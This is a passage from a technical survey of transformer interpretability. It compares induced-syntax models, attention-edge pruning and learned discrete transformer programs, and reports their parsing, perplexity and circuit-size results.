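Ordinary attention applies a softmax over words for each head, whereas UDGN applies one over its eight heads for each pair of words. This is meant to let each head specialise in one grammatical relation, such as subject or object. For example, the softmax might give one head 0.7 and divide the rest among the others. Multiplying by m then reduces that head's weight to 0.57 and the total for all eight to 0.82. UDGN also uses the receiving word to compute a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that scale down each entry of the incoming vector, so two words can receive different information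 from the same source.

Both mechanisms matter for the parse. When Shen and colleagues removed the gates, UDGN's UAS fell from 49.9 to 26.1. When they let heads act independently, it fell to 40.4. Perplexity on blanked-out words also rose, from 59.3 to 69.5 and 73.6 respectively. The heads specialised to some extent. For the relation that attaches prepositions, the strength of the best-matching head correlated at 0.65 with the human label, compared with 0.43 in an ordinary transformer.

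### Trees built during generation

StructFormer and UDGN use the words on both sides of a blank to fill it, so neither generates text from left to right. Hu and colleagues published a model that does, the Generative Pretrained Structured Transformer (GPST), in March 2024. GPST builds binary constituency trees, in which every phrase has exactly two parts. These trees don't mark head words, so GPST has no UAS.

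Its parser is an inside-outside autoencoder. The inside pass works upward from single words and computes a vector for each phrase. For example, "like a banana" can split after "like" or after "a". For each split, a small transformer composes the vectors of the two parts, and a scoring function rates how well they fit together. If a softmax turns the ratings into 0.9 and 0.1, the phrase's vector is 0.9 times the first composition plus 0.1 times the second. The outside pass then works downward and computes a vector for everything surrounding each phrase. The model has to predict each word from its outside vector alone, and a poor grouping makes the word harder to predict.

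To extract a tree, the model splits the sentence at the highest-scoring point, then splits each part the same way until only single words remain. Training alternates between finding this tree with the current parameters and updating the parameters as if the tree were correct, which is called hard expectation-maximisation. Trying every split of every phrase would take time proportional to n³, where n is the sentence length. GPST prunes the options and processes many phrases in parallel, so it needs only roughly log n successive steps.

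The second component generates the sentence and its tree together, using two actions and a stack. GEN produces a word and puts it on top of the stack. COMP removes the top two items, composes them and puts the result back. For the reading with insects, the sequence is:

GEN(fruit), GEN(flies), COMP, GEN(like), GEN(a), GEN(banana), COMP, COMP, COMP

The first COMP makes "fruit flies" a unit. The last three build "a banana", "like a banana" and the whole sentence. If the sentence meant that fruit flies through the air, the model would generate "flies" and then "like", with no COMP between them. At each step, three transformer layers predict the next action. If that action is GEN, at least nine more layers predict the word.

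Earlier models of this kind were slow to train because they computed compositions one after another. GPST instead feeds the phrase vectors from the inside pass to the generator all at once. At 1,024 tokens it trained about 63 times as fast as Ordered Memory, an earlier unsupervised model, though it still took 1.5 to 5 times as long as an ordinary GPT.

The next-word loss was a poor training signal for syntax. It favoured left-leaning trees, whether or not they were correct, because they give the generator more composed context at each step. Hu and colleagues therefore blocked its gradient from reaching the split scores. Without the block, agreement with human trees fell from 57.5 to 42.5 on the F1 measure explained below. GPST's tree is thus an intermediate step in next-word prediction, but it is learned mainly from the task of reconstructing words using the context on both sides.

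### The original results

Constituency papers usually report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's phrases that annotators also marked) and recall (the share of the annotators' phrases that the model found). The parsing scores below all come from section 23 of the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank or from the treebank's standard test set.

| Design | Training text | Word prediction | Agreement with human parses |
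|---|---|---|---|
| StructFormer, 2020 | Penn Treebank, about 1 million words | Masked perplexity 60.9 (transformer 64.1) | UAS 46.2, F1 54.0 |
| UDGN, 2022 | Penn Treebank | Masked perplexity 59.3 (transformer 68.9) | UAS 49.9 |
| GPST, medium size, 2024 | OpenWebText, 9 billion tokens | No perplexity reported | F1 54.7 left to right, 56.3 with the whole sentence |

These were respectable scores for parsers that had never trained on an annotated tree. A rule that always branches to the right gets an F1 of 39.8, and binary trees can score at most 84.3, because the human-annotated trees are not all binary. But specialised unsupervised parsers scored just as well, and one from 2018 had a UAS of 47.9, higher than StructFormer's. StructFormer was attractive because the same network was also a good language model.

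The same StructFormer model, tested on the same sentences, has a UAS of 46.2 against Stanford dependencies but only 36.2 against the CoNLL scheme. The score also depends on design details that hardly affect prediction. Shen and colleagues trained a version whose attention heads could read only from a word's dependents, not from its head word. Perplexity rose by about two points, to 63.2, while UAS fell to 15.2, with a standard deviation of 18.2 across runs. Models that predict words almost equally well can therefore have very different trees, which weakens the argument that prediction alone leads to syntax.

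The benefit to prediction shrank as the training text grew. StructFormer's perplexity on the BLLIP news corpus was 39% lower than a transformer's with 1 million tokens, 6% lower with 5 million and 4% lower with 14 million. UDGN had lower perplexity than the transformer on its two smaller datasets but higher perplexity on the two larger ones, reaching 19.7 against 17.0 on the largest, which had 42 million tokens. This pattern is consistent with a built-in parser mostly supplying knowledge that a transformer could get from more text. However, after further training to judge how similar two sentences are in meaning, UDGN averaged 76.8 across seven datasets, compared with 69.1 for the transformer.

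GPST was the first of the three to be trained on billions of tokens. Hu and colleagues compared it with GPT-2 models of about the same size, trained on the same text. The medium-sized GPST averaged 79.0 on GLUE, a collection of language understanding tasks, against 77.5 for GPT-2. On 34 sets of grammatical tests, the medium model scored 87.2 against GPT-2's 83.0, but the small one scored slightly below GPT-2, at 82.6 against 83.3. GPST and GPT-2 scored nearly the same on summarisation.

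More text did not give GPST better trees. When parsing left to right, the small model reached an F1 of 55.3 after training on WikiText-103, which has 116 million tokens, but only 51.4 after training on the larger OpenWebText. Hu and colleagues suspect that web addresses and other noise in OpenWebText hurt its parsing. They also trained each model further on the text of the Penn Treebank and kept the checkpoint that did best on a validation set. If "best" meant the highest F1, they used human-annotated trees to select the model, though not to train it.

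### Where a choice is discrete

StructFormer and UDGN compute with probabilities both during and after training, so they don't make the discrete choice of links that explicit routing requires. A discrete graph appears only when a researcher takes each word's most likely head word, and this graph leaves out some of the routing. In the example above, it would show "small" attached only to "cats", although the model also let "small" read from "chase" at 0.12.

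For UDGN, Shen and colleagues also applied spanning-tree decoding to get a valid tree, which linguists require. Before decoding, the most likely head word matched the human one for 52.7% of words. Decoding lowered this to 49.9%.

UAS takes the direction of links into account, but the part of UDGN that predicts words never receives it, because m is the same in both directions. Direction comes only from the rule that each word's probabilities over its possible heads sum to one. If five words all link to one verb, it is easier for each of the five to assign high probability to the verb than for the verb to assign high probability to all five. This may be why UDGN improved on StructFormer so little when direction is ignored, with 61.8% of links correct against 61.6%.

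GPST comes closer to explicit routing. During generation, COMP joins exactly two items, and the sequence of actions determines the tree. During training, each phrase vector blends several splits, so the generator's inputs differ from those it receives during generation. Hu and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may be one reason GPST gained less in generation than on GLUE.

Two other features limit how much GPST's tree determines its predictions. For the grammatical tests, the model kept up to 300 candidate parses and added up their probabilities, so its predictions did not depend on a single tree. The generator also has ordinary soft attention over all its earlier steps. The tree determines which phrases get their own vectors, but a later word can still draw on any earlier word directly.

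### Induced and supplied structure

None of the three designs uses annotated trees in its training loss. Other models get their structure from an outside source, and their graphs can be easier to read while showing much less about what a model learns on its own.

In *GiLT*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran existing parsers over the BLLIP corpus and trained a transformer to predict the resulting dependency graphs along with the words. After training, the model needs no outside parser. For each new word, it predicts how many links to add, adds the highest-scoring ones, and computes three features of the graph so far: how many links each word has, how far apart words are along the links, and how deep each word lies below the root. These features adjust the attention scores, but attention stays soft and can reach any earlier word.

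GiLT's links are discrete while the model runs, unlike those in StructFormer and UDGN. With one type of semantic graph, GiLT scored 79.7 on grammatical tests, compared with 72.1 for a transformer without graphs, at almost the same perplexity (14.9 and 14.8). A larger transformer did no better than the smaller one, so GiLT's extra parameters don't explain the gain. But the loss penalised every departure from the outside parser's graph. Huang and colleagues show that GiLT correctly predicted every link in "Writing long reports every week is boring", but this shows only that it learned to reproduce that parser's output. With ordinary dependency trees in place of semantic graphs, the grammatical score was only 72.3, so a structure that people can read doesn't necessarily help the model.

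An outside tool can also determine which links are permitted. Pratyush (2026), in *Grammatically-Guided Sparse Attention for Efficient and Interpretable Transformers*, labelled each word's part of speech with spaCy and wrote rules for which parts of speech may attend to which. For example, adjectives may attend to nouns, and verbs to nouns, pronouns and adverbs. The strict version blocks every other link. With it, a tiny two-layer model classified 872 film-review sentences as positive or negative with 82.0% accuracy, the same as with full attention. A looser version, which only favours certain links, got three more sentences wrong.

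Pratyush concludes that many attention links may be redundant. The experiment can't show that the remaining links are sufficient because they are grammatical, since it has no comparison with a random mask that blocks as many links. The marker whose vector feeds the classifier can also attend to every word, so the model could classify sentiment from individual words without using the grammatical links. The rules also don't amount to a parse, because an adjective in a sentence with two nouns can attend to both. Pratyush leaves the study of interpretability to future work.

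Some models start from supplied structure and then alter it. Hashimoto and Tsuruoka first trained a version of their parser on a treebank, which gave it a UAS of 92.5%. They then trained it further on translation, and its UAS fell to 18.9%, lower than the 24.5% of the version that had never seen a treebank, although it translated better.

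## The case for pruning attention to a few edges

StructFormer, UDGN and GPST all fix the general form of the structure before training, either giving each word one likely head word or splitting each phrase into two parts. Other researchers think a model can have readable links with no grammar built in. They let any token read from any visible token but penalize every link, so training keeps a link only if it improves prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. The result doesn't have to be a tree, since a token can read from five others or from none.

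### A penalty on every link

The argument for the penalty comes from models of physical scenes. In *SPARTAN*, Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) trained a transformer to predict how objects move, with each object as a token. One test used the video game Pong, where the rules determine which objects affect each other at any moment. The ball always affects the paddles, which follow it, but a paddle affects the ball only when they collide.

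Lei and colleagues argue that soft attention is a poor guide to the links between objects. A soft model can predict a paddle's movement as long as it gives the ball some weight. Training doesn't require it to give the ball the most weight, or to give the irrelevant score display little, so any threshold on the weights may keep false links and drop true ones. If training penalizes every link, a false link makes the objective worse without improving prediction, and a missing link makes prediction worse.

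To test this, they counted the edges on which the learned graph and the true graph differed. In Pong, SPARTAN was off by 1.51 edges on average. An ordinary transformer with thresholded attention was off by 6.37, even with the threshold that best matched the true graphs. The two models predicted about equally well, with errors of 8.60 and 8.83, so good prediction alone did not produce a readable graph. This is strong evidence for the penalty, but it comes from a game with four objects and a known true graph to check against, which ordinary text does not have.

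### Gates on a pretrained language model

In work first posted in December 2025, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied the method to language models that had already finished training. Each head computes the dot product of every query and key as usual, then draws a Bernoulli gate for each pair of positions:

Aᵢⱼ ~ Bern(σ(qᵢ·kⱼ))

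Here σ is the sigmoid, and A is a table of zeros and ones. The output of the head is

[A ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ / √d)] V

where ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry.

Because the same dot product controls both the gate and the weight, the method needs no new parameters and can start from an existing model. But the gate is much sharper than the weight, because only the softmax divides the dot product by √d, which is 8 in GPT-2. Suppose a head attends over ten tokens, and the dot product is 5 for one of them and −5 for the other nine. The first gate opens with probability 0.993 and each of the others with probability 0.007. After division by 8, the softmax's inputs are 0.625 and −0.625, so the first token gets a weight of only 0.28. If only the first gate opens, the head passes on 0.28 of that token's value and discards the rest of the weight. The nine closed tokens still affect the output, because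 their scores count in the softmax's denominator.

Training minimises the expected number of open gates, added up over all layers, while keeping the loss at or below a target τ. To do so, it looks for the solution of

max over λ > 0, min over θ: Σ E[open gates] + λ(loss − τ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and λ is a Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between adjusting θ and adjusting λ. When the loss is above the target, λ rises and prediction counts for more. When the loss is below the target, λ falls and more gates close. At any given moment, an edge is worth keeping if it lowers the loss by more than 1/λ. Researchers therefore choose how much accuracy to give up, and the price of an edge follows from that. Lei and colleagues had adopted this scheme because a fixed penalty was hard to set, and one that was too high removed every link.

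The two papers count links differently, which affects how readable the result is. Draye and colleagues add up the edges in each layer separately, while SPARTAN's penalty also counts chains that run through several layers. Take "The keys to the cabinet" again, and suppose that three later words each need information about both nouns. If each word reads both nouns directly, there are six edges. If "cabinet" first copies the needed information from "keys", and the three words then read only "cabinet", there are four. A penalty on edges alone is lower for the second arrangement, even though its map shows the three words attending to "cabinet" and not to "keys". SPARTAN's penalty is lower for the direct links, because it adds the three two-step chains to the second arrangement, for a total of seven. The simpler penalty can therefore encourage indirect routes that make attention maps misleading.

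### How few edges remain

Draye and colleagues pruned GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion.

| Model | Length of training texts | Original loss | Target loss | Edges left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 tokens | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 512 tokens | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the targets allow perplexity to rise by about 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo. The pruned OLMo scored close to the original on standard benchmarks.

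A 64-token text has 2,080 visible pairs of positions, counting each token paired with itself, so GPT-2's 144 heads have about 300,000 possible edges. If the percentage refers to visible pairs, about 660 of these edges stay open, or ten per token. Keeping one edge per token in every head would leave 3.1% open, so most heads must have no open edges at most positions. For OLMo, which has 1,024 heads, the same calculation on a 512-token text gives more than 1,100 edges per token. A dependency tree has one link per word, so even a very small percentage can leave far too many edges to read as a parse.

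The training texts were short, partly because most circuit research uses short prompts. In a preliminary test, Draye and colleagues pruned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on texts of up to 8,192 tokens. The pruned model kept about 0.4% of its edges and found a fact hidden in a long text 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for an unpruned model.

GPT-2 is known to direct much of its attention in later layers to the marker at the start of the text, as BERT does to its separator. Pruning also reduces this attention to about zero from layer 5 on. This fits the suspicion of Clark and colleagues that heads attend to such markers when attending elsewhere would not be useful, since a gated head can attend to no token at all.

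Draye and colleagues conclude that much of the computation in attention is redundant. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), including Draye, also suggest that many attention patterns may be noise. Two of Draye's results complicate this conclusion. Prediction became much worse when the team kept only the largest weights in the original models without retraining. After retraining, only 5–10% of GPT-2's open edges were among the strongest edges of the same head in the original model, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Retraining evidently moved much of the computation to new edges as well as removing unneeded ones.

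The open edges therefore describe the pruned model and reveal little about the original. Draye and colleagues accept this because they want to reorganise the computation, not preserve it. But anyone who wants to explain a model already in use would first have to replace it with its pruned version. Barez and colleagues name the need for fine-tuning as the main limitation of this approach.

### Sparse attention without a penalty

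*Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019), in which each head learns its own α, is a useful comparison because its models could drop links but were not penalized for keeping them. Most heads became denser early in training, and some turned sparse after about a thousand steps. In the encoder, which reads the source sentence, the heads split into a very sparse group and a fairly dense one. Heads in the decoder, which writes the translation, generally stayed denser. The paper speculates that because a decoder sees only earlier words, it might lose too much information by ignoring many of them. GPT-2 has the same restriction but can work with a fraction of a percent of its edges, so the decoder heads may have stayed dense because training did not penalize dense attention.

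Sparsity did make some heads easier to describe. One joined the pieces of words that the tokeniser had split, and kept 99.09% of its attention weight within the word. The best sparse head scored 89.8% on a measure of this behaviour, while no softmax head scored above 80%. But a head can have a clear function without any weights of zero. Another head, with an α of 1.05, close to softmax, linked question words to the question mark at the end of the sentence. It put 99.5% of its weight on the question mark, compared with 98.5% for its counterpart in the softmax model. None of these functions is a grammatical relation of the kind in a dependency tree, and the paper describes its analysis as a study of what heads do, not an explanation of predictions.

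*The Dual-Stream Transformer* trains its models with ordinary softmax and sharpens attention only afterward, by multiplying every attention score by up to 16. Loss rose by 16% to 27%, depending on how freely information could pass between heads. Performance did not collapse, which the paper takes as evidence that the models had learned discrete algorithms that don't need soft attention.

The damage looks greater when measured in perplexity. In the version whose heads mix as freely as in a standard transformer, loss rose from 1.80 to 2.16, which corresponds to a 43% rise in perplexity, from 6.0 to 8.7. Draye's target for GPT-2 allowed an increase of 2%. The comparison is rough, because the dual-stream models have at most 29 million parameters and were trained on school materials. Still, like the failed attempt to keep only the largest weights, it suggests that a model trained with soft attention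 makes some use of the blends and needs more training to do without them.

The dual-stream design produced more specialised heads. In a version that keeps heads separate, one head picked out the correct earlier mention of a person or thing 48.3% of the time. In the version with free mixing, several heads did so 25–30% of the time. Those links show which words refer to the same thing, not which word depends on which. The paper doesn't compare its attention maps with parses.

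### Smaller circuits

Draye and colleagues judge readability mainly by the size of the circuits behind particular behaviours. One test prompt is "Then, Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to", which should continue with "John". They use activation patching to find the heads responsible. They run the model on the prompt and on a corrupted version, swap one head's output between the runs, and measure how much the model's preference for the right name changes. They then rank the heads by this effect, keep the highest-ranked ones, and disable the rest. The circuit is the smallest set that preserves 90% of the original preference.

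In a task that required GPT-2 to copy a repeated sequence, the pruned model needed 9 heads and the original needed 61. Other tasks included choosing a year later than a given one and completing the documentation of a computer function. In the main comparisons, the pruned models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. The smallest reduction in heads still leaves a reader most of them to study, but the largest reduction in edges makes a circuit small enough to draw. About 40–50% of the most important heads were the same in the original and pruned GPT-2, so the heads kept some of their division of labour even though most of the edges had changed.

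To learn what information the heads move, Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces GPT-2's feedforward networks and represents their computation with a small number of active features. A researcher can label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. An attribution graph then shows the estimated contribution of each feature to later features and to the predicted word. When attention is soft, a feature at one position can affect a feature at another through many heads and intermediate positions, so explaining a single link in the graph can involve a long list of query–key pairs. Pruning shortened that list by a factor of 16.1. Transcoders take a lot of compute to train, and Draye and colleagues did this analysis only for GPT-2.

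### Adding numbers and finding opposites

The clearest example of the method is a toy experiment in which Draye and colleagues trained two small transformers from scratch to add two-digit numbers. Each had four layers with one head per layer. One used ordinary attention, and the other was trained with a fixed penalty on edges. Both learned to add correctly, but the ordinary model spread information about each digit over nearly all positions.

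The sparse model's links follow the column addition taught in schools. For 47 + 38, the position that produces the last digit of the answer attends to the 7 and the 8 in the first layer, and the position that produces the tens digit attends to the 4 and the 3. In the second layer, the tens position also attends to the carried 1, which raises the sum of 4 and 3 from 7 to 8. For 42 + 35, which has no carry, this second-layer link is absent. The pattern is easy to recognise because the procedure is already familiar. There is no agreed procedure for predicting ordinary text, so a similarly sparse pattern there could be much harder to interpret.

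The language example is the prompt *The opposite of "large" is "*, which the model should continue with "small". The attribution graph for the pruned GPT-2 began with 459 features, and removing the weakest left 82. Most of these fell into four groups, related to opposites, size, quotation marks and the final answer.

The answer depends on information passing from "large" to the last quotation mark, where the model predicts the next word. Only a few heads carry much of it, and at the last position they attend almost exclusively to "large". To explain why, Draye and colleagues broke the queries and keys down into features. By that stage, features for size and for opposites are both present at "large", and they make its key match the query. The heads' value and output matrices then turn the representation of "large" into one of "small".

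This account gives more detail than an attention map alone could, but parts of it rest on human judgement. In the examples Draye and colleagues list, one feature in the "opposite" group responds to "wider", as in "the wider region". The graph also had a replacement score of 0.82, meaning about 82% of the influence on the answer ran through features and the rest through errors in the transcoder's approximation. In their impact statement, Draye and colleagues warn that sparse circuits "should not be treated as complete explanations of model behaviour".

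### Sparse links and syntax

Draye's paper does not compare the open edges with dependency parses, either in the main text or in the appendices. Its examples also give reasons to expect the two to differ. In *The opposite of "large" is "small"*, "large" attaches to "opposite", and "opposite" attaches to "small". No dependency joins "large" directly to the answer, although the prediction relies on that link. In the prompt about Mary and John, the model has to bring "John" from the first sentence into the second, but a dependency tree covers only one sentence. Links like these help predict the next word, and a penalty on edges does not favor grammatical links over them. The circuits are smaller, but there is so far no evidence that their edges form readable dependency trees.

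An older experiment suggests that a penalty can at least preserve syntactic attention. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) put a gate on each whole head in the encoder of a translation model and penalised the number of open gates. From English to Russian, closing 38 of the 48 heads lowered the score by only 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, the score fell by 0.25 BLEU with just four heads left. The heads that stayed open longest were mostly those that attended to a neighbouring word or to a word in a particular grammatical relation.

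Voita and colleagues compared their heads with parses from an automatic parser, and with a positional rule that always picks the most common distance for each relation. Before pruning, the best head for linking verbs to their direct objects matched the parse 78% of the time, against 41% for the positional rule. The figures were 52% and 35% for linking subjects to their verbs, and 74% and 72% for linking nouns to their adjectives, so the adjective head may have learned little beyond position. On the subtitles, a model pruned to 17 heads still had heads for every function the team had identified.

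But their gates were the same for every sentence, and the surviving heads used ordinary soft attention. The experiment shows which heads matter most for translation, but it doesn't select individual links within a sentence. The encoder also had access to the whole sentence, whereas GPT-2 computes each word's links without access to the words that follow.

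## The case for making the whole computation discrete

Pruning removes links from a model but does not show what the remaining links carry. To describe what the heads of the pruned GPT-2 carried, Draye and colleagues had to train a second model, the transcoder. Some researchers conclude that discrete links are readable only if their contents are discrete too. They build models in which every head passes on a named value, such as a letter or a word class, so that one can print the whole network as a program.

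### Programs compiled into transformers

In 2021, Weiss and colleagues published RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a language for such programs. Its two main operations correspond to the two halves of attention. `select` compares the query at each position with the key at every position under a yes-or-no rule, which gives a table of zeros and ones, like a hard attention map. `aggregate` then averages the values at the selected positions. In a program that reverses a string, for example, each position selects the one equally far from the other end and copies its letter.

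Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a RASP program into transformer weights. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), the compiled models use only hard attention and often have more layers than they need. Researchers know which algorithm a compiled model runs, so they can check whether an interpretability method finds it.

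Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, compiled hand-written programs into a transformer that has only discrete attention. In one type of task, the prompt pairs "the program was translated by a compiler" with the logical form "translated (a compiler, the program)", and the network has to put a new passive sentence into the same form. The researchers can explain what every connection does because they designed the network. The network proves that a discrete transformer can do the task, but the researchers did not train it, so it does not show what a model would learn from data.

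### Programs learned from examples

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) worked in the opposite direction, training a restricted transformer on examples and then converting it into a Python program.

In an ordinary transformer, two heads can write to the same numbers in the residual stream. A Transformer Program instead divides the stream into named variables. Each variable takes one of k values, which the model encodes as a 1 and k − 1 zeros. The stream starts with two variables, the token and its position. Each head appends a new variable without changing the old ones, so after L layers of H heads the vector at each position has (2 + LH)k entries.

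A head reads three variables, one as its query, one as its key and one as its value. Its matching rule is a k-by-k table with a single 1 in each row, which assigns one matching key to each query. If several positions match, the head attends to the closest, and if none does, it attends to the marker at the start of the sequence. It copies the value from that position alone, which keeps its output discrete, because an average over several positions might not be a valid value.

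Two other components do what copying can't. Numerical heads count how many positions match. Feedforward layers read a few variables and output one new value, so each layer is equivalent to a lookup table. A table for two variables with eight values each has 64 rows. A final classifier adds up a learned weight for each variable and picks the answer with the highest total. These weights are real numbers and the only part of the model that isn't discrete.

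Friedman and colleagues choose the variables and fill in the tables by training with Gumbel-softmax at a falling temperature. They then take the most likely option for each variable and table entry and print the result as code.

### A two-layer program

Their simplest example has two layers with one head each. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, as in "b3c4a3c". The model must output the number that followed that letter earlier, here 4, or "unknown" if the letter is new. Condensed, the learned program is:

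```python
def preceding(query_position, key_position):
    return key_position == query_position - 1

def same_letter(query_token, key_before):
    return query_token in "abcd" and key_before == query_token

before = read_closest(query=positions, key=positions,
                      value=tokens, rule=preceding)
answer = read_closest(query=tokens, key=before,
                      value=tokens, rule=same_letter)
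```

The head in layer 1 copies the previous token into a new variable, `before`:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | start | b | 3 | c | 4 | a | 3 | c |
| `before` | start | start | b | 3 | c | 4 | a | 3 |

The token at position 7 is "c". The head in layer 2 finds the position where `before` is "c", which is position 4, and copies the token there, "4". If a letter has not appeared earlier, no position matches, so the head reads the start marker. The program got every test sequence right.

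Ordinary transformers learn the same two-step arrangement, known as an induction head, but the later head's attention map would show only that "c" attends to "4", not why. In the program, the reason is visible in `key=before`, so readers can follow a chain of heads through the code.

The actual code lists the positions one at a time and, oddly, has position 9 read from position 0 instead of position 8. This does no harm, because position 9 can hold only the final letter of the longest sequences, and no later step depends on what came before that letter. A reader can establish this from the code without running a test.

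### The original results

Friedman and colleagues next tried seven tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used to illustrate RASP, on sequences of at most 8 or 16 tokens. On five of them, the best program got more than 99% of the output right. The best programs for the other two scored 98.4% at counting how many distinct tokens share a frequency and 75.7% at ranking tokens by frequency. Standard transformers did better on most tasks, by more than 50 points in the hardest setting, which had longer sequences and a larger vocabulary.

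The learned programs were rarely what a person would write. A RASP program can sort with two layers and one head, but the best learned sorter had three layers of eight heads. A smaller learned sorter was about 300 lines of Python. One of its heads checks whether the input contains a 1 for early output positions and a 4 for later ones. Friedman and colleagues attribute this mainly to the training method, since for many tasks they could write a perfect program that training failed to find.

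They also tagged names in Reuters news sentences as people, places, organisations or other entities. The model learned four variables for each word, each with 32 possible values. The program reached an F1 of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer and 66.2 for a rule that gives each word its most common tag. They describe their text classification results as on par with those of standard transformers of similar size.

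One head in the tagger copies a variable from the previous word. If that variable has the value shared by "at" and "In", the tagger scores the current word higher as a place. In "in London" this link matches a dependency, but the head reads the previous position whatever word is there, so it has learned an offset rather than a grammatical relation. Friedman and colleagues did not compare the links with parses. They also did not train a program to predict ordinary text, so their experiments leave open whether a fully discrete language model would learn syntax.

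### Whole answers and failing inputs

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke audited the method in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (October 2026). They trained 2,160 models on nine algorithmic tasks and counted an answer as correct only if every token in it was right. Earlier work had scored each token separately.

| Task (best model) | Tokens correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
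| Histogram (how often each value occurs) | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Sorting | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Matching two types of bracket | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Addition with place markers | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

Better training data helped with addition, but turning a soft model into a program could still greatly reduce its accuracy. Partway through training, one addition model gave 90.50% of answers correctly while its choices were still soft, but the Python program Lee and colleagues extracted at that point got only 14.16% right. After further training gradually sharpened the model's choices, the final accuracy was 56.12%. On a harder counting task, five runs all exceeded 99.89% while soft, but their final scores ranged from 32% to 100%. The later layers had probably adapted to receiving blends of options rather than single choices.

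A program with a perfect test score could also be wrong on other inputs. One histogram program made no errors on its test set, so Lee and colleagues translated it into logical constraints and used a solver to search for an input it would get wrong. The solver found an input of seven 4s, for which the right answer is 7 at every position, but the program returned 6.

The code showed that the error came from the classifier. A numerical head correctly counted seven 4s, but the classifier could only choose among the labels 1 to 6. The program takes its labels from the training data, which contained no example with a count of seven. If each value is drawn uniformly from six symbols, only one in 46,656 sequences of length seven repeats a single value throughout, so a random sample of 20,000 could easily contain none.

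Lee and colleagues added examples with counts of six and seven and retrained the model from five random starts. The five retrained models answered all 335,922 possible inputs correctly. Before this repair, they had also checked a separately trained model of the same size on every input. It failed on 42, and 36 of those involved a count of six, for which it did have a label. The solver found the failing input and the code showed that a label was missing, but the missing label explained only some of the failures that retraining removed.

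For sorting, a similar repair mostly failed. After about 30 attempts with different mixtures of training data, one model passed every check, but the other four models trained on the same mixture did not all pass, and one still failed on 68 inputs.

Frequency ranking was harder to explain. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the program should return 4, 3, 1, listing each value once from most to least frequent. It returned 4, 4, 1. At the second position, one head supplied a correct count of four for the value 4. Without that count, the classifier scored the answer 3 slightly above the answer 4 (15.894 against 15.797). The count lowered the score of 3 by 8.584 and the score of 4 by only 1.445, so the program chose 4. A larger program, retrained on more data with more ties, returned 4, 1, 1, again because a correct count had the wrong effect on the scores.

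Both programs have more than 2,000 lines of code, with 96 learned heads and lookup tables. Lee and colleagues could trace single errors through them but did not recover either program's ranking algorithm. Reading the code line by line is enough to find a missing label but not to understand a program this long. In the errors they traced, the discrete parts produced correct results, and the error arose when the classifier added up its real-valued weights. Making the weights discrete would not necessarily help, because a reader would still have to work out how dozens of correct intermediate results combine.

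One response is to make the programs shorter. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) built a Discrete Transformer whose variables are single numbers and whose heads copy one number from one position. Each small feedforward network usually takes only two inputs, so a search program can often replace it with a formula such as 2u₁ + u₂, where a Transformer Program would need a lookup table. They describe each head by testing whether it reads from a fixed distance or reads the largest or smallest recent value. Heads that fit neither pattern had no effect on the final programs. That may not hold for ordinary text, where a word's head word is neither at a fixed distance nor the word with the largest or smallest value.

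### Language models with bounded features

*Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) applies a looser version of the idea to language models with 125 million parameters. It makes only the contents of the links, the value vectors, more discrete. In an ordinary head, an entry of the value vector can be any number. Oskin passes each entry through a sigmoid, which keeps it between 0 and 1, so that it can stand for the degree to which a feature is present. Penalties during training push the entries towards 0 or 1. The queries, keys and softmax are unchanged, so attention stays soft.

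The feedforward layers come from Oskin's earlier paper, *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026). Each fuzzy-logic unit computes two numbers between 0 and 1, A and B, and from them the products AB, for "A and B", and A(1 − B), for "A and not B". If A is 0.9 and B is 0.2, the products are 0.18 and 0.72. In the complete models, between a quarter and half of the feedforward units are of this kind, and the rest are conventional.

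Oskin first judged readability by how decisively a channel (one entry of a value vector) switches on and off. A channel counts as selective if more than half of its values lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1 and its variance across tokens is at least 0.003, which excludes channels stuck at one value. With suitable penalties, 44–62% of attention channels were selective in models with conventional feedforward layers. When Oskin combined both changes, only 30–35% were selective, and most channels in the early layers stopped responding to the text.

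This test measures the shape of a channel's activity, not what the channel represents. A channel can switch cleanly on and off for words that have nothing in common. Oskin reports that about half of the selective channels are easy to interpret, such as one that responds to "everyone", "users" and "politicians".

The main worked example is "It was the best of times, it was the", which the model completes with "worst". Oskin split the score of "worst" into contributions from each component. The largest came from feedforward units, including one that promotes superlatives and another that promotes negative words. The superlative unit computes "A and not B" from two features that both respond to determiners such as "the", and Oskin does not claim to understand why that works. Attention contributed little to the score, so the example gives almost no evidence about which links between words the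 model used.

### Readability as a training target

The penalty that pushes values towards 0 or 1 turned out to have a flaw, which Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, traced to an identity. If a channel's value v has mean μ, the average penalty is

E[v(1 − v)] = μ(1 − μ) − variance

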